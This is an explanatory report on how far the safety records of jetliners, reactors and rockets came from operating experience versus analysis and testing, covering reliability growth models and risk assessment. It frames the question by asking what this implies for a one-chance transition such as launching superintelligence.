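# Learning by doing and advance preparation in the safety records of aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

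## The question and the terms it needs

In the study of dangerous technologies, learning by doing means reducing risk by finding and correcting faults once a technology is in real use. Advance preparation means all the safety work done before then: analysis, design margins, and tests of parts or prototypes. Aircraft, reactors and rockets have all had plenty of both, and it is harder than it seems to tell how much of their safety came from each. The answer matters most for an undertaking in which the first failure would leave no chance to try again.

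The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft that became the first jetliner in commercial service in the early 1950s, is an ordinary case. Its makers had pressure-tested it, but two Comets crashed. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, a sociological study of how engineers come to trust complex machines, traces the oval windows of later airliners to these accidents. The Comet's rectangular windows concentrated stress at their corners, where cracks began, and the pressure tests had missed this because they imitated flight imperfectly. The Comet was then grounded. By the time its makers had corrected the fault, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), Boeing and Douglas had built its lessons into the 707 and the DC-8 as fail-safe features, meant to keep one broken part from bringing down the whole aircraft.

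That sequence requires survivors with the time and money to study the wreckage. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a single event with some probability of killing everyone at once. The single launch is a simplification, and he grants that a real deployment might be gradual. If a launch failed in the way he models, nobody would be left to investigate it or design a second system.

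This report tests the claim that failure rates in dangerous technologies fell mainly through operation and the investigation of accidents. If so, an undertaking with only one attempt has to do without the main thing that made other technologies safer. Downer argues that, for jetliners, tests and models never match the world closely enough to expose faults that appear only once in a billion hours of flight. Since the critical systems of jetliners do fail that rarely, he thinks their makers must have got the necessary knowledge from service. His later essay, *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, describes engineers who calculated and measured whatever they could and then spent decades reducing the remaining uncertainty by "using their failures as a scaffold and guide". Downer calls rigorous analysis vital, but says that its usefulness runs out long before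 a design reaches the reliability that passengers now expect.

Whether a technology's safety comes mainly from experience depends on how safety is measured. Suppose that analysis and testing bring a new aircraft to one catastrophic failure in 10,000 hours of flight, and that decades of service bring its successors to one in a billion. Measured by the failure rate, experience contributed far more, because it cut the rate by a factor of 100,000. But a passenger on the first ten-hour flight already had about a 99.9 percent chance of landing safely, due to preparation alone. An airline that plans to fly for fifty years should care about the rate, while someone who will fly only once should care about the odds on that flight. So the claim that safety comes mainly from experience could be true of a technology's long history and still leave open how safe a first attempt can be.

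Jetliners may also be a special case. Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that the practices that make them reliable carry over to other technologies much less well than people suppose. This is a good reason to look at reactors and rockets before generalizing from aircraft.

### Before and after first use

First use is the first time the complete system operates under real conditions with the full consequences at stake. For the Comet, this was passenger service, which began some time after the first flight. Discussions of safety often contrast everything before first use with everything after it, which fails to distinguish three sources of safety that work differently.

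Analysis on paper comes earliest and costs least. An engineer writes down how a structure or circuit should behave and works out when it would fail. This method can cover conditions too dangerous to stage, such as losing the engines on both wings over an ocean, but only those the engineer thought to include and described correctly.

Tests before first use are done on a physical object instead of the description. The object can behave in ways that nobody predicted, which is the point of testing it. But the testers choose the conditions, and they can't be sure they have reproduced every feature of real service that matters. According to Downer, the Comet's pressure tests did not reproduce all of them.

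Experience after first use includes conditions that nobody chose, and it supplies the reliability figures for most products. Downer gives the example of the infantry rifle, whose reliability figure is a record of how often such rifles have failed, plus an assumption that the future will resemble the past. That assumption can be wrong. When American infantry began fighting in Vietnam, a humid climate and changed habits of discipline undermined much of the data on their rifles. Anyone who relies on experience therefore has to ask, as a tester does, whether the conditions still match those in which the data were collected.

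A test is a small piece of doing, and it differs from other doing more in its stakes than in its method. In 1935 Boeing entered a four-engined bomber, the Model 299, in a US Army Air Corps competition. Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences* that the only one Boeing had built crashed and burned on its first official test flight. The flight was as real for the crew as any later one, but for the army it was a trial whose failure it could tolerate. The army disqualified Boeing from the competition but ordered thirteen test aircraft. After several more versions that were closer to prototypes than to products, the design became the B-17 of the Second World War, of which Boeing built 6,981.

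The loss of the two Comets was a recoverable failure, one after which people can still investigate, correct the fault and try again. A recoverable failure can still be severe. The people aboard died, and the National Academies' account adds that the British aircraft industry never regained its position. The losses were recoverable because somebody remained who could learn from them, though much of the benefit went to competitors in another country. A one-chance transition is a change that must be gone through once and whose failure would leave nobody able to try again. The number of deaths matters to this definition only insofar as it affects whether anyone is left to make another attempt.

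Experience with one machine also becomes preparation for the next. The designers of the 707 had learned from the Comet before their own aircraft carried passengers. Regulators do the same on a larger scale. The National Academies observe in a report on aircraft certification that improvements in the standards for new types have frequently come from aircraft already in service. An engineer who applies such a standard is doing advance preparation with knowledge gained from other people's accidents. Anyone dividing the credit between learning by doing and advance preparation has to decide which of them that knowledge counts toward. For a one-chance transition, the practical question is whether people have already run anything similar enough to have had the same accidents. Whether trial and error on smaller or weaker systems can provide that experience is in dispute.

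### State risk, step risk and the risk-reduction curve

Some dangers grow with waiting, and others come from acting. Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the standard terms for these, state risk and step risk, in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it accumulates with the time spent there. The entry gives the example of an asteroid impact, which, unless somebody prevents it, is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. A steady risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to nearly one in ten over a century. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from making a change, and in general its size doesn't depend on how long the change takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example. Economists have since adopted these terms, and *Existential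 Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) treats state risk and transition risk as separate cases.

Airline travel has features of both step risk and state risk. Each take-off is a small step with its own risk, but an industry that makes millions of them a year faces a rate of accidents, much as it would under a state risk. Learning by doing can lower that rate because each correction protects all later flights, whereas a step taken only once has no later attempts to protect.

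Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease runs a small risk of death every day, and the risk accumulates. An operation replaces it with a much larger risk on a single day and, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years of life. The patient may do well to wait if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. The analogy illustrates the trade between the two kinds of risk, but humanity would face a final, one-chance step without the surgeon's experience. The operation is a single step for the patient, but the surgeon has done it before and learned much of the necessary skill from earlier patients, including some who died.

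The background hazard is the yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes, which continues during a postponement. Its size affects how much a delay is worth. The discussion guide *Superintelligence 27* reports that, in the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk of AI itself, and therefore thought fast progress in computer hardware largely undesirable. His 2026 paper instead considers only people now alive and counts their ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, against waiting. Those deaths aren't a catastrophe of the kind included in the background hazard, but they enter the calculation in the same way and make long delays look much worse.

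A step risk alone creates no presumption for or against delay. Waiting helps only if the step becomes safer in the meantime. A risk-reduction curve shows how much safer by plotting the probability that a transition fails against the preparation time spent before it. Another year of work reduces that probability a lot where the curve is steep but only a little where it is flat, and the background hazard continues during the delay.

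Bostrom uses such a curve in formulas to find the best time to launch, and he has risk fall at different rates in different periods. It falls at a moderate pace before the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study only its precursors and develop theory. Once the system exists, they can run it under constraint and look for its faults directly, so he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year. After that, he expects risk to fall at about the original moderate pace for several years, and then very slowly with no definite end.

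This shape is a reasoned assumption, which Bostrom did not fit to any record. Its steep part depends on what people can learn from the real system before they commit to it or, in the terms above, on the yield of tests before first use. The Comet is some evidence for caution, since its makers had the real aircraft and had tested it under pressure. But it is only one case, and a history of the faults that tests missed doesn't show how many they caught.

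### Falling cost and falling risk

"Learning by doing" is a phrase from economics, where it is usually applied to cost. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the points fell roughly along a straight line, so cost dropped by a constant proportion each time the number built doubled. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, gives the relation for labour as *bN*<sup>−1/3</sup>, where *N* is the number of the airframe and *b* is the hours that the first one took. Each doubling cuts the hours by about a fifth. Labour fell faster for the B-17, by 28 percent per doubling in Mishina's simplest fit to the data. He reports that direct labour averaged 142,837 hours for each airframe delivered in September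 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944.

The term "learning curve" overstates how certain it is that this was learning. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright took care not to use the term. Only one of Wright's three explanations is unambiguously a kind of organisational learning, and the others fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. Mishina raises the same doubt on statistical grounds. A factory's monthly output usually rises along with its cumulative total, so the data alone can seldom separate the effect of producing faster from the effect of having produced more.

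Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into the theory of economic growth in 1962. Growth models of the time assumed that technology simply improved over time. Arrow objected that such trends were "basically a confession of ignorance" and gave policymakers nothing to act on. He wanted an account in which experience produced the improvement, and he used Wright's airframes as evidence. He also concluded from a survey of learning theories that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. That conclusion is slightly at odds with Wright's curve, which measures experience by the number of copies built of the same aeroplane.

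Other economists plotted improvement against elapsed time instead of output, supposing it might come from something other than production. Mishina calls this "learning by thinking". A risk-reduction curve also has time on its horizontal axis. Anyone who draws one for a one-chance transition is relying on learning by thinking, helped by whatever tests people can run, whereas the well-known successes of the learning curve come from factories that were already producing.

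Wright's result is about production costs and should not be read as a law of safety. A factory can measure the cost of every airframe it finishes, but reliability is what Downer calls a "negative" property, the absence of failure. A safe landing gives very little information about a fault that strikes once in a million flights. Repetition can reduce labour hours even when nobody understands why, but it does not remove a latent defect, a fault that is present but has not yet shown itself. If the Comet had kept selling, the thousandth aircraft might have cost far less to build than the first and still had the same defect around its windows.

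Reducing cost and improving safety can even conflict. Downer describes manufacturers who held back commercially promising materials and layouts because changing the design would have made part of their service record irrelevant. They also paid for long investigations that added nothing to output. Studies of learning about safety therefore need a different measure of experience. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examines what airlines learned from their prior accidents and incidents. An unfamiliar kind of accident is also a new problem in Arrow's sense, unlike another identical airframe, but it lowers the risk of later flights only if somebody finds the cause and changes something.

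## How operating experience lowers a failure rate

Reliability growth is engineers' term for the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and remove its defects. Each improvement takes five steps: a defect causes a failure, evidence survives, investigators find the cause, engineers correct it, and the correction reaches everyone who operates the same system. *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a US Department of Defense handbook for managers of military equipment development, describes nearly the same process and distinguishes repairs from fixes. Replacing a broken part with an identical one is a repair, and the machine will go on failing as often as before. A fix lowers the failure rate by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate and maintain the machine.

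### Where the loop can break

A defect stays hidden until it causes a failure, and which defects cause failures depends on the conditions. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the Pentagon uses statistical models of reliability, gives the example of a system that engineers test first at low temperatures and then at high ones. They may fix the faults that appear in the cold and still see more failures in the heat, even though the system has fewer faults than before.

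Investigators can miss a cause of an accident when evidence is lost or misleading. In December 1879 a storm blew the highest girders of the Tay Bridge in Scotland into the river, along with a train carrying 75 passengers. Henry Petroski recounts in *American Scientist* (2004) that a court of inquiry blamed cross-bracing too weak for the gale. The engineer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck the bridge that night. More than a century later, researchers enhanced old photographs of the wreckage and found many broken lugs on the tie bars, which suggested that passing trains had shaken a loose structure until its metal fatigued. Builders of later truss bridges allowed for much stronger winds and took more care over details, so they probably guarded against both causes. If they had only strengthened their bridges against wind, the fatigue problem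 might have remained.

Even when engineers know the cause of a failure, managers may decide not to fix it, for instance because the fault lies in equipment bought off the shelf. Fixes also seldom work completely. The fix effectiveness factor is the fraction by which a fix lowers the rate of the failures it addresses. In the US Department of Defense's historical data, this factor averages 0.70, with averages for individual systems between 0.55 and 0.85. A typical fix therefore leaves 30 percent of the fault's original failure rate. Fixes that engineers delay until the end of a round of testing tend to be less effective, because engineers have less chance to notice that a fix isn't working or has introduced a new fault.

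Any change to a system can introduce a new fault, even a change that has nothing to do with the system's safety. NASA used Freon to apply insulating foam to the Space Shuttle's external fuel tank until a directive from the US workplace-safety agency required it to stop using Freon. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that far more debris then struck the orbiter. By a later estimate, the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 percent.

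Finally, a lesson learned in one place may not reach people elsewhere. In 1999 the Passerelle Solferino, a new footbridge in Paris, swayed so much on its opening day that it had to close. London's Millennium Bridge opened the following June and closed after three days with the same problem. People walking push sideways at half the frequency of their footfalls, and once a deck starts to sway they fall into step to keep their balance, which makes it sway more. Crowds on foot had already made large road bridges sway in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987. According to Petroski, footbridge designers generally regarded those events as anomalies.

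### The Duane and Crow models

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published an analysis of failures during the development of aircraft equipment. According to NIST, the US standards institute, he plotted the average time between failures against total operating time on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. Many engineers have since found the same pattern in other equipment. A decade later Crow gave the pattern a statistical form, now usually called the power-law model, in which failures occur at random but at a rate that changes with time.

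The model gives the expected number of failures up to time *t* as

*N*(*t*) = *λt*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *λ* sets the scale and *β* the shape of the curve. The failure intensity, meaning the rate at which failures are arriving at time *t*, is the derivative of this:

*λβt*<sup>*β*−1</sup>

The failure rate stays constant if *β* is 1, falls if *β* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With *λ* = 1, *β* = 0.5 and time in hours, the model predicts 10 failures in the first 100 hours and only 90 more in the next 9,900. As operating time increases a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000 hours, the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, from 0.05 to 0.005 an hour.

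Duane thought that a value of 0.5 would suit almost any system. The US Department of Defense rejects this, based on later programmes. It uses the growth rate *α*, which equals 1 − *β*. For systems whose use it measures in time or distance, *α* has averaged 0.34, with a range from 0.23 to 0.53. Missiles have had a higher growth rate, with a median of 0.47. At 0.34, each doubling of operating time cuts the failure rate by about a fifth, and a tenfold cut takes nearly 900 times as much operating time. Wright's labour hours happened to fall by the same proportion, about a fifth, with each doubling of output.

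As with Wright's curve, a straight line on logarithmic paper doesn't show why the failure rate falls. The power law also describes a failure rate that no real system could have. It is infinite at the start, can fall without limit, and falls smoothly even while engineers leave the design unchanged. The National Research Council's panel accepted such models for planning tests and, with checks, for tracking progress. It did not support using them to forecast reliability without comprehensive validation, which it expected would regularly show that the forecasts fail beyond the very near future. Time on test is often a poor guide to reliability, because an hour in a laboratory chamber can expose quite different faults from an hour in the field.

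Duane's data came from development programmes, and the military figures describe testing before deployment, so these curves record advance preparation. The loop works on a test stand as well as in service if the test is realistic enough and the failures are tolerable. The curves therefore support the view that complex systems improve by failing, but they don't show that the failures have to happen with passengers aboard. Development tests miss some faults. One Army planning curve that the panel reproduces includes a 10 percent drop in the time between failures when a system moves from development tests to operational ones.

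### Why common defects go first

Suppose a new launch vehicle has 110 latent defects. Ten of them would each destroy it on one flight in 50, and the other hundred would each destroy it on one flight in 5,000. Their risks add up to 0.22 per flight. (The chance that at least one strikes is slightly lower, about 0.20, because two might strike together.) Suppose also that whenever a defect strikes, investigators find it and engineers remove it completely before the next flight.

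A defect that strikes with probability *p* on each flight is still there after *n* flights with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The expected sum of the remaining risks is therefore

10 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>*n*</sup> + 100 × 0.0002 × 0.9998<sup>*n*</sup>

The table gives average results, with losses slightly overstated because it counts two defects that strike on the same flight as two losses.

| Flights completed | Common defects left | Rare defects left | Summed risk on the next flight | Losses so far |
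|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 98 | 0.046 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 82 | 0.016 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 14 | 0.003 | 96 |

Risk halves in the first 40 flights, about the pace that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to several real launch vehicles. By the hundredth flight, risk has fallen by almost four-fifths and about 11 vehicles have been lost. Another 17 are lost over the next 900 flights, which reduce risk much less. A common defect has a 50% chance of appearing within 35 flights, while a rare one needs about 3,500 flights to have the same chance. Removing a common defect also reduces risk a hundred times as much as removing a rare one. The National Research Council gives the same two reasons why early tests tend to bring the largest gains.

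Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite earlier research suggesting that the failure rates of faults follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. If so, the rates can differ by large factors, and there is no clear point at which the common faults are gone and only rare ones remain.

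Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* gives an upper bound on the failure rate that holds however the rates of individual faults are spread. A system that starts with *N* faults has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(*et*) after a period of use *t*, where *e* is about 2.718. A fault that strikes at rate *r* is still present after time *t* with probability *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, so on average it contributes *re*<sup>−*rt*</sup> to the failure rate. A frequent fault contributes little because somebody has almost certainly removed it by then, and a very rare one contributes little because it seldom strikes. The largest possible contribution, 1/(*et*), comes from a fault that strikes about once in time *t*, and *N* such faults give the bound. For the 110 defects above, the bound is 0.40 after 100 flights and 0.040 after 1,000, since reducing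 the bound tenfold takes ten times as many flights.

Both calculations assume perfect fixes. If each correction removed only 70 percent of a defect's risk, and nobody went back to a defect after correcting it once, the risk in the example after 1,000 flights would be about 0.08 instead of 0.016. The US Department of Defense builds this into a ceiling that it calls the growth potential:

*M*<sub>*I*</sub> / (1 − *MS* × *d*)

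Here *M*<sub>*I*</sub> is the initial average time between failures, *MS* is the share of the initial failure rate that managers are willing to address, and *d* is the average fix effectiveness. With *MS* at 0.95 and *d* at 0.70, the time between failures can at most triple. This roughly matches past systems, which entered testing at an average of 30 percent of their eventual goal.

The ceiling is proportional to *M*<sub>*I*</sub>, so a design that starts out twice as reliable can also end up twice as reliable. The department blames poor initial reliability for the many systems that completed a programme of testing and correction and still missed their requirements. On this model, the effects of advance preparation and learning from failure multiply, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the final reliability came from each, though one can still ask how far either would have got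 alone.

### When learning is fast

The table counts flights rather than years. A large fleet might complete 100 flights in a day, while an expensive rocket might need decades. For experience to lower the failure rate, the units also have to be alike, so that a defect found in one is present in the others. Fragola and Booth (1989), in *Current Launch Vehicle Practice and Data Base Assessment*, a study for the US Air Force, found that launch vehicles were only about 90 to 95 percent reliable and suspected that the remaining variation between units was the main barrier to improvement. They noted that reusing engines can add to this variation, because a manufacturer that needs fewer engines has less reason to invest in automated production, so each engine is more like a prototype and differs more from the last. Engineers then learn less about the other engines from an accident caused by the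 peculiarities of one.

Learning also goes faster when the design changes little. Reliability growth models usually assume that the only changes between tests are corrections. When developers also add new functions, as they often do with software, the new faults can outnumber the corrected ones. The jetliner makers who held back promising materials were limiting design changes so that their service records would stay relevant.

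Some failures are also easier to diagnose than others. Software usually fails in the same way each time it receives the same demand, so an engineer who can recreate the demand can observe the failure. This may partly explain why, as the US Department of Defense notes, software fixes may be more effective than average. Investigators may never confirm the cause of a hardware failure that leaves no wreckage and no data.

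Lastly, the people in charge have to survive the losses and be willing to pay for more. The launch vehicle in the example becomes fairly reliable only after 11 vehicles have been destroyed, which a military programme without crews might accept but an airline could not. Near misses can supply some of the same evidence without the loss of a vehicle. But if the first loss would end the programme or kill everyone in it, only the table's row for zero flights matters.

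### Success that outruns experience

A correction that works can still be lost later, partly because of a long run of success. In 1977 Paul Sibly completed a doctoral thesis on four collapses of large metal bridges, and he and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, published a paper on the same theme. In the passage that Petroski quotes, they conclude that the engineers had provided the strength that accepted methods required, but had extended those methods to bridges that behaved in a new way. They found that, over years of successful building, the profession had forgotten what the methods were based on, and with it "their limits of validity".

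The builders of the Dee Bridge in northern England joined cast-iron beams end to end and reinforced them with wrought iron, a form that had worked on shorter spans. At almost 100 feet, it was the longest bridge of its type. The government inspector disliked the form but passed the bridge in 1846, more or less admitting that he did so because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing up. It collapsed the next year, just after workers had added gravel to the roadbed. The Quebec Bridge, a cantilever that would have been the longest in the world, followed the admired Forth Bridge in Scotland and exceeded its span by almost 100 feet. It fell during construction in 1907 with 86 workers on it, and 11 survived.

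The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State comes closest to being a case of engineers simply forgetting a lesson. In the nineteenth century, John Roebling studied suspension bridges that wind and marching soldiers had destroyed, and he added diagonal stay cables to his own bridges to limit motion caused by wind. Twentieth-century designers thought these stays were unnecessary and left them out, while making their bridges narrower and more slender. By the end of the 1930s, several bridge decks were moving in unexpected ways. Engineers added cables but couldn't agree where to put them because they didn't fully understand the motion. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles an hour.

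The Tay Bridge fits less well, since none of its individual spans went beyond the experience of the time. The spacing of about 30 years between these cases has attracted the most attention, but it is weak evidence for a cycle because the pattern is flexible and drawn from a handful of chosen collapses. Sibly and Walker suggested that the spacing might reflect a gap in communication between one generation of engineers and the next, but they admitted that it could be coincidence. Petroski extended the pattern and expected a major failure around 2000. When no large bridge fell, he counted the swaying footbridges in Paris and London. After a bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that this "might still be in the range".

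The mechanism behind it is more convincing than the dates. A record of safe operation covers only the conditions people have already experienced, but it makes them more willing to go beyond those conditions. Successful corrections can have the same effect. In the 1990s engineers added dampers to many cable-stayed bridges to control their vibrating cables. Petroski worried that this success had made the engineers confident they could cure any problem in a new bridge, although they still did not fully understand the aerodynamics.

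### Other reasons why failure rates fall

A failure rate can fall for decades for reasons other than operating experience. Suppliers produce better alloys and electronics, regulators write new rules, manufacturers replace whole designs, and the conditions of use may change. A Duane curve gives some idea of how much one design could improve through operation alone. With *α* at 0.5, cutting the failure rate by a factor of 100,000 would take ten billion times as much operation. The curve isn't trustworthy over such a range, but it suggests that improvements that large depend on people carrying knowledge from one design to the next or getting it from somewhere other than accidents.

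Benjamin and colleagues roughly estimate how much better technology and experience each lowered failure rates. In Duane's data for hydromechanical devices, the initial failure rate was as much as 12 times the mature one. They attribute a factor of 2 to better technology and the remaining factor of 6 to the removal of unrecognised risk, the part of the true risk that an assessment leaves out or badly underrates. For Army equipment, whose failure rates fell by as much as a factor of 6, the same method leaves a factor of 3. They did not measure the factor of 2 in either set of data, but chose it because known risks on the Space Shuttle had fallen by about that much. If better technology contributed a factor of 4 for the hydromechanical devices, the factor left for experience would be 3 instead of 6.

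Learning by doing is even harder to separate from advance preparation when a new design is based on an older one. The American rocket Thor failed in five of its first ten launches. When engineers developed the Delta rocket from it, they replaced the components that had proved unreliable, and most of the risks behind Thor's early failures were gone before Delta first flew. Delta's engineers had prepared by learning from Thor's failures, as the 707's engineers had from the Comet's.

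Tracking failures by cause would give better evidence. If engineers correct a faulty valve and valve failures then drop while other failures continue, the correction probably caused the drop. Better materials or stricter inspection would be more likely to reduce many kinds of failure at once. It also helps if some operators install a correction years before others, because the late adopters show what would have happened without it.

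Researchers can also separate the effect of use from the effect of time by comparing designs that were used heavily with designs that were used little over the same years. If both improved equally, their own operating experience can't have mattered much. Researchers can also compare a new design's first year with its predecessor's last. If the new design's failure rate starts much higher and then falls, some of the necessary knowledge was specific to the design and came only with use. If it starts lower, researchers have to check the engineering records to find out which improvements came from accidents, tests or analysis.

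All of these comparisons need a fair number of failures. Engineers tend to make changes after a cluster of accidents, and a cluster is often partly bad luck, so the accident rate would probably have fallen afterwards even if they had changed nothing. A statistician can allow for this with hundreds of failures, but with only three or four there is little evidence beyond the investigators' account of what went wrong.

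## What analysis and testing can show before first use

Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail before it has a service record, if they know how often its parts fail. The standard method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). An analyst lists the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimates how likely each one is and adds up the probabilities. The method became well known through the Reactor Safety Study, which the US government published in 1975.

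A hypothetical plant overheats unless its pumps, which run on grid power, keep running. The grid fails once in ten years. When it does, either of two diesel generators can supply enough power, and if neither works, the crew has an hour to connect a portable pump. An event tree starts from the grid failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works.

| Generators | Crew connects pump | Outcome | Frequency per year |
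|---|---|---|---|
| Supply power (0.9995) | Not needed | Safe | 0.09995 |
| Fail (0.0005) | Yes (0.9) | Close call | 0.000045 |
| Fail (0.0005) | No (0.1) | Damage | 0.000005 |

The figure of 0.0005 comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Here, the generators supply no power if both fail to start or if their shared switchboard breaks. Each generator fails to start on one attempt in 50, so both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The switchboard breaks with probability 0.0001, which brings the total to 0.0005. The plant therefore suffers damage about once in 200,000 years. In a real PRA, analysts repeat this for every initiating event they can think of and for thousands of parts.

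Even a rough tree can show a designer which backup equipment is worth adding before anyone has had an accident. A third generator would cut the damage rate almost fivefold, but nearly all the remaining risk would then come from the switchboard, so a fourth generator would be a waste of money.

### What the sum leaves out

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if the generators fail independently. If one generator failure in 20 has a cause that would stop both, such as water in a shared fuel tank, the estimated damage rate nearly triples. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines when it flew into volcanic ash in 1982. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided down out of the cloud.

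Analysts can also miss a sequence altogether. Suppose that once in 2,000 years a flood cuts off the grid, disables both generators and keeps the crew away from the pump. This would add 0.0005 a year to the damage rate, a hundred times the original total. Better data on generators would not reveal it. According to Downer, the assessments for the Fukushima nuclear plant contained wrong assumptions about both tsunamis and the independence of the backup generators.

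In the example, the crew either connects a pump or fails to, but real crews also do things that nobody put in the tree, such as switching off working equipment. In January 1989, one engine failed on a British Midland 737 that could have flown on the other. The crew shut down the good engine, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth, England. Downer notes that the pilot disregarded the vibration gauges because pilots generally thought such gauges unreliable.

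Interactions between parts are even harder to list. A system of 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that where many parts affect one another quickly, some combination of trivial faults will eventually cause a disaster. Interactions can also destroy a system when no part has broken. The European rocket Ariane 5 used guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and on its first flight in 1996 a number became too large for the software to handle. The guidance computer and its identical backup both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by running the old software with the new rocket's trajectory.

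Omitting accident sequences from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can only lower its estimate of the total risk, while errors in assessing the included sequences can raise or lower it. No procedure can establish that every sequence has been included. A PRA is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a design, which probably share many of the same omissions, than for deciding whether either is safe enough. NASA analysts have proposed adding an explicit margin for unrecognised risk.

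### How much a clean test record proves

A test of the complete system can expose an unforeseen interaction, but it takes an enormous number of tests to show that failures are very rare. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the probability that it completes *n* independent trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>

when *p* is small. This falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials are enough to support a claim of 99 percent reliability, and 3,000 support 99.9 percent.

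The standard for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand units running day and night about 342 years. The standard isn't excessive, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and each aircraft has many such systems.

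*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, uses a standard ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure in a single unit, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 units at once. Butler and Finelli also consider whether reliability growth models could shorten the wait. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. If that trend continued to the required level, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take more than 300,000 years to appear.

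This waiting time depends on how often the system has to act. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second and could fail on any of them. If a system handled only one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they would need about 16 months to reach the same standard. Butler and Finelli warn that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that testers need time to check whether the answers are right.

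Another way to interpret a clean record is to ask what it predicts. Suppose an observer begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then watches a system run for *t* hours without failing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

which gives it only an even chance of repeating the run it has just completed. Engineers rarely start from such ignorance, since they know something about the materials, the design and similar machines. But this means that most of their confidence in a very reliable system has to come from that knowledge, because the tests are too short to supply it.

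Engineers usually try to get around the limit by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure probabilities, as in the fault tree. This works only if the parts fail independently, which is as hard to test as the whole system. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If two of them are independent, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

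For software, there is direct evidence that failures in different versions of a program are not independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can detect dependence only when failures are fairly common, so they can't establish independence at the low failure rates that airliners require.

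### Downer's argument about similarity

The statistics above also assume that each trial resembles real use. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that engineers must always judge which differences between the two matter. They can check some of these judgements with further tests, but those tests depend on the same kind of judgement.

Experts can be sincere and competent and still disagree about what a passed test means. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of tests in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. One test uses sixteen small birds to represent a flock, but an airliner at Dallas once left 430 dead starlings on the runway. The birds hit the engine at 200 knots, although aircraft can legally fly at 250 knots or more at low altitude. The US Federal Aviation Administration says the slower speed probably puts more stress on the critical part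 of the blade, but the Airline Pilots Association calls this unproven.

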